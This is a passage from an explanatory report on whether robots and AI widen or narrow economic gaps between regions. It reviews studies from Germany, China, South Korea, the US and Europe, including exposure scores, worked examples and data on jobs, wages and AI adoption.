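The new jobs in Germany were mostly in services that firms buy from other firms, such as IT, cleaning and security, while in the United States local services shrank. Some of the German gain may come from factories contracting out work that their own staff used to do, which would move jobs between sectors without creating any. All of the gain came from robots in car making. Germany exports many cars, so cheaper production could increase sales abroad, and some of that money would be spent near the plants. A region whose factories mainly sell to a market that has stopped growing would not get this benefit.

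Robots did little to change the economic gap between regions in Germany. The counties that got more robots were, if anything, slightly richer to begin with, and their total employment and average wages hardly changed compared with other counties.

### Did automation help China's poorer west?

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Reduce Regional Inequality?*, Li and Hao (2021) studied 30 Chinese provinces from 2001 to 2015. They compared an index of "industrial intelligence," which is broader than a count of robots, with purchasing power, measured as the average wage divided by the local price index. A one-point rise in the index was associated with a gain in purchasing power of 10.8 units in the west, 6.9 in the east and 3.2 in the center, where the average across provinces was about 310 units. ITIF, an American technology think tank, concluded from the study that AI had narrowed gaps in living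 standards between regions, though it dates the evidence to 2005–2015.

The study does not support a conclusion that strong. Its figures are gains per point of the index, and the effect on the gap also depends on how many points the index rose in each region. If the index rose by 10 points in the west and 20 in the east, purchasing power would rise by 108 units in the west and 138 in the east. The center, which is also poorer than the coast, gained least per point, so the results do not show that poorer regions generally gain more. The difference in gain per point between west and east is small enough to be chance, but the difference between west and center is not.

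The causal evidence is also weak, because Li and Hao did not use an outside source of variation, such as robot use in other countries, to predict automation. They showed that the results held when they used the automation index from one or two years earlier, and that purchasing power did not predict the index. These checks make it less likely that higher wages caused automation, but government spending in the west or the move of factories inland, for example, could still have raised both.

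Average wages can also rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs, as in the earlier bookkeeper example. The study shows that automation and wages rose together in the west, but not that automation narrowed the gap.

Li and Hao found, however, that a higher index went with more patents in eastern and central China but not in the west, with the largest increase in the east. If new products and firms follow patents, automation could widen China's regional gap later, even if it raised western wages at first.

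### What AI-driven robots could change

Most industrial robots repeat movements that a specialist has programmed, which suits car plants, where every door is in the same place. AI could let robots recognize objects and adjust to them, so that they could pack meat, pick fruit or move goods in a warehouse. Much of this work is in industrial and rural regions, although forecasts differ on which regions have the most. Office AI should change work first in expensive cities. If it replaced well-paid staff there, it would tend to narrow the regional gap, while robots that replaced factory and farm workers elsewhere would tend to widen it.

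Losses from a new wave of robots could widen regional gaps more than earlier losses did, because some industrial regions have since become poor. Saginaw, Michigan, where income per person was less than half of New York's in 2021, is one of the ten American commuting areas predicted to have the most robots. If AI brought five times as many robots as arrived between 1993 and 2007, spread across regions in the same way and with the same effect per robot, Pittsburgh would lose about 2 percentage points of employment and 4 percent of wages compared with Omaha, and Detroit would lose far more.

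The effect per robot could also be smaller. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots reduce employment by taking over tasks, but they also lower costs, which raises demand for the remaining work. The larger the savings, the more that demand rises. With their figures, the simplest version of the model implies that robots would start to add jobs when they made a task about 60 percent cheaper, twice the saving Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed for the robots of the 1990s and 2000s. AI could lead to savings on that scale, but the new jobs might not be in the regions that lost the old ones. Germany's experience suggests that they are more likely to be in the same regions if factories there are selling more and employers retrain their staff.

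Robots will probably affect regional gaps later than office AI. A firm can subscribe to an AI assistant in a day, but to use a robot, it has to buy and install the machine and rearrange work around it. About two-thirds of the cost of a robot has gone to the specialists who install, program and maintain it. AI could cut the programming cost and speed up the spread of robots, but firms would still have to pay for the machines and the installation.

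## Which regions do the work that AI can do

Robots mostly changed regions that had car plants. AI software can reach every region, but it changes a local economy only if people there do the kind of work it can do. Economists measure this with exposure, the share of a region's work that AI could do or greatly speed up. They give each occupation a score, multiply it by the occupation's share of local jobs, and add up the results:

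regional exposure = sum over occupations of (share of local jobs × exposure score)

The formula is the same as the one for predicted robots, with occupations in place of industries. Suppose office jobs score 0.5, meaning AI could do or greatly speed up half of the work, and all other jobs score 0.1. A city where half the jobs are in offices has an exposure of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. A rural region where a fifth of the jobs are in offices has an exposure of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

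### The same exposure can widen or narrow the gap

Suppose income per person is 130 in the city and 100 in the rural region. How this gap changes depends on what AI does to the exposed work.

| | City | Rural region | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 130 | 100 | 1.30 |
| Exposed work becomes 10% more productive | 133.9 | 101.8 | 1.32 |
| 10% of exposed work disappears | 126.1 | 98.2 | 1.28 |
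| All exposed work disappears | 91 | 82 | 1.11 |

The city has more exposed work, so it gains more if AI makes that work more productive and loses more if AI replaces the workers and they find nothing else to do. For small changes, the ratio moves by roughly the difference in exposure times the effect on exposed work, here 0.12 × 10 percent, or 1.2 percent.

That is a small change. The pay gap between the densest and sparsest American areas widened from 1980 to 2015. For exposure alone to widen the gap in the example by the same proportion, AI would have to make exposed work more than five times as productive. Even if every exposed task disappeared and nothing replaced it, the city would still be richer, because the rural region would lose its office work too. So a large change in the regional gap would probably need more than a difference in exposure, such as city firms using the same tools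 much better.

The example also holds prices fixed. If law firms in the city used AI to cut their fees, some of the gain would go to their rural clients.

### How researchers score occupations

Most scores start from a list of tasks. O*NET, an American database, describes more than 1,000 occupations by their tasks and the abilities they require. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues went through those tasks with AI experts. They counted a task as exposed, such as emailing a customer to confirm an order, if a person using a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could do it equally well in half the time. Their narrower measure covered what the models of the time could do without additional software. A broader one, for the near future, added tasks that would take half the time with software that someone could easily build around the same models.

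The OECD's *Beyond automation* (2024) used these ratings to compare regions. It calls an occupation exposed if at least 20 percent of its tasks are exposed, and highly exposed if at least 50 percent are. Programmers and translators were highly exposed even on the narrower measure, while insurance underwriters were highly exposed only on the broader one. Home health aides had no exposed tasks on the narrower measure.

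The OECD study measures a region's exposure as the share of its workers in occupations above the cutoff, so each occupation counts as either entirely exposed or not exposed. This can make changes look sudden. If a new tool raises the exposed share of a clerk's tasks from 18 to 22 percent, every clerk in the region counts as exposed at once. This may partly explain why 26 percent of workers in OECD countries count as exposed on the narrower measure and about 70 percent on the broader one.

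Other researchers get their ratings from different sources. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked online gig workers to link ten uses of AI to 51 human abilities, then scored each occupation by the abilities it needs. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate the occupations. About 65 percent of American jobs and 57 percent of Canadian jobs count as exposed under the gig workers' ratings, but only 18.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries do under GPT-4's. A figure for a country or region therefore means little without its definition of exposure, and comparing regions on the same set of scores is more informative.

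Researchers calculate a third kind of score by comparing the text of AI patents with descriptions of tasks. A task that resembles many patents gets a high score. Patents cover industrial and medical systems as well as chatbots, but companies can patent products that nobody buys. AI companies also classify what people ask their chatbots to do, which gives scores based on observed use. These scores leave out work that people could give to AI but have not tried giving it, so they measure adoption as much as exposure.

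Some researchers also try to separate workers whom AI would help from workers whom it would replace. Gmyrek and colleagues estimated that in high-income countries, AI could mainly assist workers in 13.4 percent of jobs and could automate 5.1 percent. Pizzinelli and colleagues rated occupations by how much they depend on things like physical presence, responsibility and talking face to face, assuming that AI is more likely to assist workers in such jobs than replace them. Occupations that need more education tend to rate higher, which would favor cities, but this is partly automatic because long training itself raises the rating. The OECD concluded that it was not yet possible to tell which occupations AI would displace.

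These ratings date from 2023, when AI mostly answered questions. An AI agent can draft a contract, check it against company records and send it for signature. AI may now be able to do from start to finish the work that raters expected it to speed up. That makes both outcomes in the example larger and replacement more likely than the ratings imply.

### Cities are more exposed to generative AI

On the narrower measure, the OECD found that 32 percent of urban workers were exposed to generative AI, against 21 percent of other workers. Across regions, exposure ranged from 13 to 48 percent. Cauca, a rural part of Colombia, had the lowest share, and Stockholm and Prague were near the top at 45 percent, according to an OECD press release. In EU countries, 36 percent of jobs in cities were exposed, compared with 21 percent in rural areas.

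On the broader measure, the share of highly exposed workers ranges from 16 percent in Guerrero, a state in southern Mexico, to 77 percent in Greater London. Much of that range comes from differences between countries. Within a country, the share in the most exposed region is on average 14 percentage points higher than in the least exposed, or about 1.6 times as high. If AI made highly exposed workers 20 percent more productive, and those workers earned the same as others, income would grow by about 3 percentage points more in the most exposed region than in the least exposed. If AI instead replaced a fifth of them, income would fall by about 3 points more in the most exposed region.

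Regions differ in exposure mainly because their industries differ. In the EU, 71 percent of workers in information and communication were exposed on the narrower measure, compared with 5 percent in agriculture. On the broader measure, almost 97 percent of workers in finance and insurance would be highly exposed, compared with 7 percent in agriculture.

Exposure to generative AI varies much less among European cities than among European rural areas. On the OECD's near-future measure, the exposed share in cities ranges only from 53 percent in Romania to 64 percent in Sweden, excluding Luxembourg and Spain, whose cities are the most and least exposed. The rural shares in Romania and the Netherlands differ by 31 points. As a result, the difference between city and countryside is under 8 points in Belgium but nearly 35 in Romania, where many rural people still work on farms. Whatever generative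 AI does to office work, its first effect on the gap between city and countryside should be much larger in Romania than in Belgium.

Earlier automation followed nearly the opposite pattern. The OECD also measured the share of jobs at high risk of automation by the technology available at the end of 2021, using experts' ratings of which skills and abilities machines could take over. About a third of manufacturing jobs were at high risk. In 22 of 28 countries, the region containing the capital had the lowest risk. Greater London had the smallest share of high-risk jobs of any region, under 1 percent, and La Guajira in northern Colombia had the largest, 29 percent. La Guajira is also the Colombian region least exposed to generative AI.

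Some regions, including Andalusia in southern Spain, Sicily and Central Greece, score low on both measures. Andalusia and Sicily are among the poorer regions of their countries. They have relatively few factory jobs that robots could take, but they also have few office jobs that AI could make more productive. If generative AI mainly raises productivity, such regions would fall further behind even without losing any jobs to it.

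The OECD warned that generative AI could worsen gaps in income and productivity between cities and rural areas. Those gaps would widen if AI mainly helped the workers exposed to it, but the exposure figures are equally consistent with the gaps narrowing.

The figures also have two technical weaknesses. First, they apply American descriptions of occupations to every country, and within a country they assume that an accountant in a small town does the same tasks as one in the capital. If small-town accountants spend more of their time visiting clients or handling paper records, the true gap in exposure between regions is larger than estimated. Second, the figures are dated, because the OECD's broader measure assumed better software but no major advance in the models, which have advanced a great deal since. Both weaknesses affect the estimated levels of exposure more than the ranking of regions,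 since chatbots can still do little of the work on farms and building sites.

### What patents add to the picture

The ranking can change when the scores come from patents. In 2023 the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, scored jobs this way, adapting a method by the economist Michael Webb. It estimated that 3.41 million Korean jobs, or 12 percent, were at high risk of replacement, according to Daum News' *Korea could see 3.41 mn jobs replaced by AI technology*. Chemical engineering technicians, power plant operators and metallurgical technicians had some of the highest scores, and doctors also scored high, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Taking Jobs from Highly Educated Professionals like Doctors and Accountants*.

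Many of the technicians on that list work in industrial provinces, at steel mills, refineries and chemical plants. A map based on these scores would show more exposure outside Seoul than a map of work that involves writing. Much of the AI that companies patented before ChatGPT was designed to recognize images, predict failures and control processes, which are useful tasks in a plant.

*AI and the economic divide* (2025) used a language model to match 24,758 AI patents filed between 2015 and 2022 with 17,879 descriptions of work tasks to estimate AI's potential impact on each U.S. metropolitan area. The areas most likely to be affected were hubs of creative industries and depended heavily on a few sectors. The paper concluded that AI could amplify existing divides.

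The finding about specialization is useful because a metropolitan area with one dominant industry has fewer other employers to take on displaced workers, so the same job losses should do more damage there. But the conclusion about divides goes further than the evidence, since the patents show where AI could affect work, not whether workers would gain or lose. If the most affected places include some of the richest, heavy losses there would narrow the gap between regions, though they would hurt the people living there.

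Researchers can also use patents to identify which industries are changing, without dividing work into tasks. For the OECD's 2026 *Employment Outlook*, Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues used a shift-share design like the one in the robot studies, but replaced robots with patents from 2012 to 2021 for digital technologies related to each industry. Exposed regions in 14 countries later had more jobs, except where the patents concerned industries with many routine manual jobs, such as machinery and computer manufacturing. The patents cover all digital technology, so the result does not isolate the effect of AI.

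Barreto and colleagues also measured how much regions' industries differ from those of their country. In the average region, about 20 percent of jobs would have to move to other industries to match the national mix, and in some regions the figure is 50 percent or more. The size of this difference limits how far a region's exposure can be from the national figure. In the example, an office job scores 0.4 more than any other job. If office jobs' share of employment were 20 percentage points higher in a region than in the country, the region's exposure would be 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 above the national figure, the largest gap that a one-fifth difference in industry mix could produce. Most regions are not specialized enough for their industry mix alone to move their exposure far from the national average.

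### From text to agents to robots

The Bank of Korea returned to the subject in September 2026, scoring each occupation separately for agentic AI, generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and physical AI (which senses its surroundings and acts through machines). It then averaged the scores across the workforce of each of Korea's 17 provinces and large cities. The Korean newspaper Hankyoreh reports the rankings in *韓国、ＡＩ普及で首都圏への雇用集中がさらに深刻化* (2026).

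In South Korea, Seoul was the region most exposed to generative AI, followed by Sejong, a planned city that houses most government ministries, and then by Gyeonggi and Incheon, which surround Seoul. The top three were the same for agentic AI, but Daejeon, a center of government research, ranked fourth. The regions most exposed to physical AI were instead North Gyeongsang, South Jeolla, North Chungcheong and Ulsan, all outside the capital area.

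The bank attributes the differences to the mix of jobs and industries in each region:

| Share of local jobs | Kind of AI with high exposure | Capital area | Rest of Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | Generative | 20.2% | 15.8% |
| Professionals | Agentic | 28.1% | 18.0% |
| Managers | Agentic | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Machine operators | Physical | 8.1% | 12.0% |
| Manual laborers | Physical | 12.7% | 14.6% |
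| Service workers | Physical | 12.2% | 13.1% |

The capital area's lead in exposed jobs grows as AI moves from producing text to acting as an agent. Clerks' share of employment is about 1.3 times as high there as in the rest of the country, but the share of managers and professionals is more than 1.5 times as high. The jobs most exposed to physical AI are spread more evenly, making up 40 percent of employment outside the capital area and 33 percent inside it. The table is only a rough guide to the bank's more detailed scores because its job groups are broad. "Professionals", for example, includes nurses and teachers as well as programmers.

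So far, jobs in Korea have grown where exposure to office AI is highest. The bank found that employment among people aged 15 to 59 in the third of occupations most exposed to generative AI rose by 247,000 in the three years from 2023. About 81 percent of the increase was in the capital area, which has about half of Korea's people. Occupations highly exposed to agentic AI gained 105,000 jobs in 2025, about 88 percent of them in the capital area. Jeong (2026), in *AI가 지역-세대 간 노동 양극화 키운다*, adds that more exposed occupations grew faster in the capital area, with no such pattern in the rest of the country.

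These figures fit the version of the example in which AI raises productivity and widens the gap, but they do not prove that AI was responsible. Professional jobs may have been moving toward Seoul for other reasons, which a count of new jobs cannot separate from AI. The bank suspects that the capital area gained more because its firms use AI more and it has more people with IT skills. Among workers in their twenties, however, employment in the most exposed occupations fell both inside and outside the capital area. The bank blames universities for still concentrating on accumulating knowledge, but the decline could also have happened because employers gave beginners' tasks to AI.

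Physical AI matters more for Korea than for most rich countries. Seoul Shinmun's *AI가 바꿀 일자리, 한국은 3개 중 1개* (2026) reports that only 34.2 percent of Korean jobs are exposed to generative AI, which ranks the country 33rd of 34 OECD members, and points to its large manufacturing sector. Employment in the occupations most exposed to physical AI has long been falling, both in the capital area and elsewhere. The bank attributes this to people avoiding manual work and to robots taking over repetitive tasks. It is concerned that faster progress in physical AI would deepen job losses outside the capital area in manufacturing, transport, lodging and food service (Hong 2026, *AI가 만든 일자리 25만개*).

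The gap would widen most if AI helped office workers while robots replaced manual ones. Suppose in the earlier example robots could do 40 percent of the work in jobs outside offices and none of the work in offices. The city's exposure to robots would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the rural region's 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If office AI made the work exposed to it 10 percent more productive and robots eliminated 10 percent of the work exposed to them, the city's income would rise by 1 percent and the rural region's would fall by 1.4 percent. The ratio of city to rural income would go from 1.30 to 1.33. If office AI and robots each eliminated 10 percent of the work exposed to them, both regions would lose 5 percent of their income and the ratio would stay at 1.30.

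The Bank of Korea also says AI could narrow the gap by raising the productivity of lower-skilled workers outside the capital area more than that of skilled workers, which could keep more young people from leaving for Seoul. Exposure scores do not capture this, because they measure how much of a job AI can affect, not how much a particular worker improves. Two regions with the same score could gain very different amounts if one had mostly experienced workers and the other mostly beginners.

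The regions most exposed to physical AI include both richer and poorer ones. Ulsan, where Hyundai has its largest car plant, has the highest output per person in Korea. Large job losses there would pull down one of the country's richest regions, while the same losses in South Jeolla, which has many farmers as well as steel and chemical plants, would fall on a poorer one. Chung Min-su, who led the bank's study, said the effect depends on how far physical AI overcomes the bottlenecks in manual work, and that it would take time to see.

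## Regional changes in jobs and wages so far

Exposure scores are forecasts about tasks, so finding out whether AI has already changed regional gaps requires comparing what happened to jobs and pay in different places. Few economists have done this, and most of them studied AI from before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Together, their results do not show that AI has widened or narrowed the gaps so far. The clearest change since 2022 is between age groups, because employers are hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations.

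### Earlier AI and jobs in American regions

Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, compared 722 US commuting areas between 2010 and 2021. Huang counted five technologies as AI: machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition, and automated vehicles that move goods around factories and warehouses. There were no figures on AI use by commuting area, so Huang estimated it with a shift-share design, which combined each area's industry mix with the nationwide share of firms in each industry that used AI. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo in their work on robots, Huang predicted adoption from use in Europe and each area's earlier industry mix, here from 1990.

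Employment fell by 1.25 percentage points and wages by 3 percent in an area at the 75th percentile of predicted adoption, relative to an area at the 25th percentile. If about 70 percent of working-age adults have jobs, the two declines together amount to nearly 5 percent less pay per working-age adult.

Several checks support the result. The areas that later adopted more AI had no unusual trend between 1980 and 2010. The result held when Huang ended the period in 2019, before the pandemic, or left out the 1 percent of areas with the most AI. Huang also adjusted for robots and competition from Chinese imports.

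Even so, the estimate looks too large to be the effect of AI alone. It is about three times the effect of robots in the same kind of comparison, yet few firms used AI in those years. Even in data processing, the leading industry, average adoption of the five technologies was only 6 percent. Huang's figures imply that a standard deviation in adoption (a typical difference between areas) is only about 1.3 more adopting firms per thousand, and that it is associated with almost a full point less employment. Some adopters are large employers, so a few firms can affect many workers. But the measure may also reflect other changes in the industries that adopted AI early.

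The areas with the most predicted adoption included San Francisco, Seattle, New York, Washington and Boston, as well as less wealthy places such as San Antonio. Losses there would mostly have narrowed the regional gap. But the losses fell mainly on workers in manufacturing and low-skill services, not on the professionals whose pay makes cities like San Francisco rich. Huang also left the highest earners out of the wage data. Top earners drove most of the earlier divergence between states, so San Francisco's average income could have pulled further ahead while its wages, as Huang measured them, fell behind.

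As with robots, the national effect can differ from the regional one. In Huang's model, if AI made production 27 percent cheaper, each additional firm per thousand that adopted it would raise the national employment rate by 0.14 percentage points and wages by about 1 percent. If the savings were small, the employment rate could fall by 0.2 points and wages by 0.8 percent.

Huang's measure combines software with automated vehicles, which do very different work. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, try to separate automation of routine work from AI that does cognitive work. In their estimates, a standard deviation more automation lowers employment in rural regions by about 3 points, and by roughly a third less in cities. A standard deviation more AI raises wages by 2.6 to 2.8 percent, mainly in cities because most of the exposed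 jobs are there. Both effects would widen the gap. But Tran and colleagues call their panel of 120 regions over six years an "illustrative calibration" and name no country, years or dataset, so the figures only show how to use the method and don't measure what happened in any real place.

### Labor's share of income in Europe

AI can also change the labor share, which is the part of a region's output that employees receive as pay. Most of the rest goes to the owners of companies and property. *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) compares the labor share with the stock of AI patents per worker in 273 regions, including British ones, from 2000 to 2017. It adjusts for other patents, investment and research spending.

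Each doubling of AI patents was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 1.6 percent in labor's share of income. Minniti and colleagues estimate that AI may have lowered the share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points over the whole period, from an average of 52 percent. With output unchanged, even the larger figure would mean only about 0.6 percent less total pay. The loss came mostly from lower wages for workers with medium or high education. Less educated workers also lost some pay, but a small rise in their employment partly offset this.

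A falling labor share does not necessarily make a region's workers poorer. If output grew by 4 percent and labor's share fell from 52 to 51.5 percent, total pay would still rise by 3 percent. The study therefore does not show whether regions with many AI patents pulled ahead. The patents also predate generative AI and show where companies and universities invented AI, which may be far from where people use it. Half of the regions had fewer than one AI patent per million workers in a typical year. The wage results by education are even rougher, because Minniti and colleagues had to estimate regional wages from national figures and each region's mix of industries.

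### Posted wages in Beijing

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, studied generative AI in only one city. They sorted almost 5 million job ads from 2018 to 2024 into 1,383 neighborhoods and had five language models rate the AI exposure of 1,605 occupations, meaning how much of the work AI could do. They compared how posted wages changed after ChatGPT's release between neighborhoods that had more exposed jobs in 2018 and those that had fewer.

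In Beijing neighborhoods one standard deviation more exposed to AI, posted wages fell by about 14 percent relative to others. The fall was 17.5 percent in 2023 and about 10 percent in 2024, though the 2024 figure could be due to chance. The most exposed neighborhoods were the city's richest business districts, including Zhongguancun, the center of its technology industry. They kept attracting highly educated workers while the pay on offer stagnated. Two possible reasons, suggested by He and colleagues, are that AI made some skilled work easier, so more people could do it, and that too many graduates were competing for the same jobs.

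This would narrow the gap between Beijing's core and its outskirts, but it does not show whether Beijing lost ground to poorer provinces. There are also reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole fall:

- Wages in the most exposed neighborhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when the government was tightening its control of technology companies. He and colleagues adjusted for this, for the pandemic and for the property slump, and the estimate did not shrink. But they had only two earlier years, 2020 and 2021, with which to check that wages had been moving in parallel.
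- They also tried a shift-share design. It gave a fall in wages too, but it failed the same check, so the neighborhoods may already have been on different paths.
- The evidence for their explanations is weak. Neither the effect of easier work nor that of crowding was clearly different from zero in the before-and-after comparison. Two other regressions appear to support them, but both also imply that a standard deviation more schooling multiplies wages by more than three, which is not believable.

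Job ads also show what employers offer new staff, not what existing staff earn. If companies in Zhongguancun advertised a larger share of junior jobs, the average posted wage would fall without anyone taking a pay cut.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

In the United States, young people have felt most of the change since ChatGPT's release. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. From November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

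More experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. Employers adjusted the number of jobs rather than base pay, mostly by hiring fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to help with their work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proven that AI caused the 19 percent shortfall. Exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, the shortfall is smaller after adjusting for education, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than ADP's records. The Dallas Fed found that employment in exposed occupations had fallen only among young workers, mostly because fewer of them were moving into work from outside the labor force. It estimated that the decline had raised total unemployment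 only slightly.

Unemployment among recent graduates has not clearly risen either. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey for June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work. The graduates' unemployment rate did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed did not change the result. This is compatible with the payroll records, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from an exposed occupation but is not unemployed.

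These national results imply only a small effect on regional gaps so far. If young workers in exposed occupations would normally make up 5 percent of workers in a technology hub and 3 percent elsewhere, a 19 percent shortfall among them would reduce total employment by about 1 percent in the hub and 0.6 percent elsewhere. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, and the effect on income would be smaller because beginners earn less than average and many find other work.

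### Unemployment in technology hubs

American metropolitan areas with many software jobs are among the most exposed to generative AI, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm. If AI were already replacing many workers, unemployment should have risen most in these places. It did at first. The national rate rose from 3.6 percent in 2022 to 4.3 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment Rates for Large Metropolitan Areas, Annual Averages*, and the rates in San Francisco and San Jose rose about twice as much. Both metropolitan rates fell the following year.

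| Unemployment rate | 2022 | 2025 | Change, 2022 to 2025 | Change, June 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose | 2.8% | 4.3% | +1.5 points | −0.5 points |
| San Francisco | 3.0% | 4.4% | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| Washington | 2.8% | 3.8% | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Seattle | 3.8% | 4.6% | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Tucson | 3.7% | 4.3% | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Tulsa | 3.1% | 3.3% | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The simple explanation that exposure to AI raises unemployment does not fit the Bay Area, because AI kept improving after 2025. It also does not fit Tulsa and Tucson, which had the largest increases in the table over the last year but are not major technology hubs. The starting year also affects the comparison, because 2022 was an unusually good year in San Jose. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose.

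The Bay Area also contains companies that make AI, and their growth can hide losses among the firms that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic were driving a revival in San Francisco's housing market while technology companies in Seattle were cutting jobs, according to *AI wealth fuels San Francisco's housing boom* (Schlosser, 2026). San Jose gained 17,600 jobs in the year to May 2026, the third-largest increase of any US metropolitan area (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

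The improvement may not last. Between May and August 2026, the unemployment rate rose from 3.6 to 4.6 percent in San Francisco, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *San Francisco-Oakland-Fremont, CA Economy at a Glance*, and from 3.5 to 4.3 percent in San Jose. These figures are not seasonally adjusted, and unemployment often rises in summer as students and graduates start looking for work.

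Averages for a whole area can also miss changes in particular groups. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) compared unemployment benefit claims with how exposed claimants' occupations were to AI. It found no statewide surge in layoffs among highly exposed workers up to May 2026. But claims had risen among graduates in highly exposed occupations and not among graduates in less exposed ones, and the rise was especially clear in the Bay Area, according to UCLA's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026). Office workers there may have been losing jobs even while total employment grew. Benefit claims also leave out most people who never found a first job, because claimants usually need a work history.

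There is little evidence on how AI has affected jobs and wages in cities in the UK and the rest of Europe since ChatGPT's release. *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (Hilman and Koltai, 2026) uses job ads that mentioned AI skills in ten countries, including the UK, Germany and the Netherlands, between December 2025 and May 2026. About three-quarters to four-fifths of the ads were for jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so cities with many such jobs would get most of the new demand. But the ads do not show how many people lost their jobs to AI or how pay changed.

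### Why average wages can rise while many workers lose

Some workers in office-heavy cities have gained and others have lost. In the ADP records, employment of 35- to 40-year-olds grew by 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while that of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 2 percent. He and colleagues cite International Monetary Fund research in which workers with AI skills earned higher pay but entry-level hiring fell by 3.6 percent. A city's average wage reflects both these changes and changes in who has a job, as in the earlier bookkeeper example.

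In a hypothetical city of 1,000 office workers, 200 beginners earn $60,000 and 800 experienced staff earn $110,000, so the average wage is $100,000. After firms start using AI, they fill only 160 of the beginners' jobs and give the experienced staff a 2 percent raise. The average wage rises to $103,500, although total pay falls by 0.6 percent. About half of the increase in the average comes from the raise, and the other half comes from no longer counting 40 low-paid workers.

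The city's income per person falls by 0.6 percent if those 40 people stay and have no work, but rises by 3.5 percent if they move away. The same change in hiring could therefore widen the regional gap in wages while narrowing the gap in employment, and it could move the gap in income either way. The 40 people may also have come from poorer regions, where their absence from the city's statistics would be harder to notice.

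The same caution applies to wage figures for 2023 to 2026. Average pay in San Francisco could rise even if most of its workers did not gain from AI, and the city could keep its lead despite a weaker job market for its graduates.

### Which way the evidence points

| Evidence | Kind of AI | What it compares | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, US, 2010–21 | Earlier | Regions | Narrower, but top earners are missing |
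| Minniti and colleagues, Europe, 2000–17 | Earlier | Regions | Unclear |
| He and colleagues, Beijing, 2018–24 | Generative | Parts of one city | Narrower inside the city, unknown between regions |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US, 2021–26 | Generative | Occupations nationwide | Slightly narrower if hubs employ more young people in exposed jobs |
| Bank of Korea job counts, 2023–25 | Generative and agentic | Capital area and the rest | Wider, though other causes are possible |
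| US unemployment rates, 2022–26 | No separate estimate | Metropolitan areas | Narrower until 2025, then wider around San Francisco |

More of the evidence suggests that regional gaps are narrowing than widening, but narrowing is not the better-supported conclusion. Huang's study ends before generative AI, the Beijing study does not compare regions, and the American payroll data have no regional breakdown. The Korean figures compare regions directly and suggest widening, but they do not isolate AI's effect. The best-supported finding, that there are fewer jobs for young people in exposed occupations, would change regional gaps by well under 1 percent.

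Little time has also passed since ChatGPT's release. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 might be the first year in which enough people used AI at work for its effects on graduates to be detectable. The main study of American robots covered 17 years, and the study that linked cheaper computing to the growing lead of dense cities covered 35. AI agents that can finish a day's work on their own are newer still, so most of the data reflect the effects of weaker tools.

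Small local effects are hard to detect in a few years of data. In the year to May 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found a change in the number of jobs large enough to distinguish from sampling error in only 12 of 387 metropolitan areas. In the earlier example of a city and a rural region, a 10 percent change in the productivity of exposed work changed the ratio of their incomes by only a little over 1 percent. An effect of that size, spread over several years, could already be under way in many places without showing up in their job figures.

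## How fast AI use spreads to poorer and rural regions

People and firms have to use AI before their region can gain from it, so if offices in rich cities adopt it years before offices elsewhere, the regional gap is wider for as long as the lag lasts. In the United States, use has evened out quickly between states, but people in rural counties are still about half as likely to use AI as people in cities.

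### Anthropic's usage index

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, compares places with an index that it introduced in September 2025:

usage index = place's share of all Claude use ÷ place's share of working-age people

A state with 2 percent of the country's working-age people and 4 percent of its Claude use has an index of 2. An index of 1 means a state's share of use matches its share of working-age people. A state's index can fall even as its residents use Claude more, if use grows faster elsewhere.

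Use was very uneven across US states at first. Anthropic (2026) found that in November 2025 the five states with the most Claude use accounted for about half of the country's total but had 38 percent of its working-age people. Income mattered less between states than between countries. The kind of work people do was the best predictor of a state's use, and the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states.

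Even so, use was spreading. Between August and November 2025, the Gini coefficient for Claude use across states fell from 0.37 to 0.32. The coefficient rises with inequality and is 0 when every state uses Claude equally for its population. If it kept falling at that pace, it would reach 0 in roughly two years.

### How the catch-up model works

Anthropic also estimated the pace with a simple model. It assumes that every state is heading toward an index of 1, and that its distance from 1 shrinks by the same proportion every three months:

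index now = (index three months ago)^β

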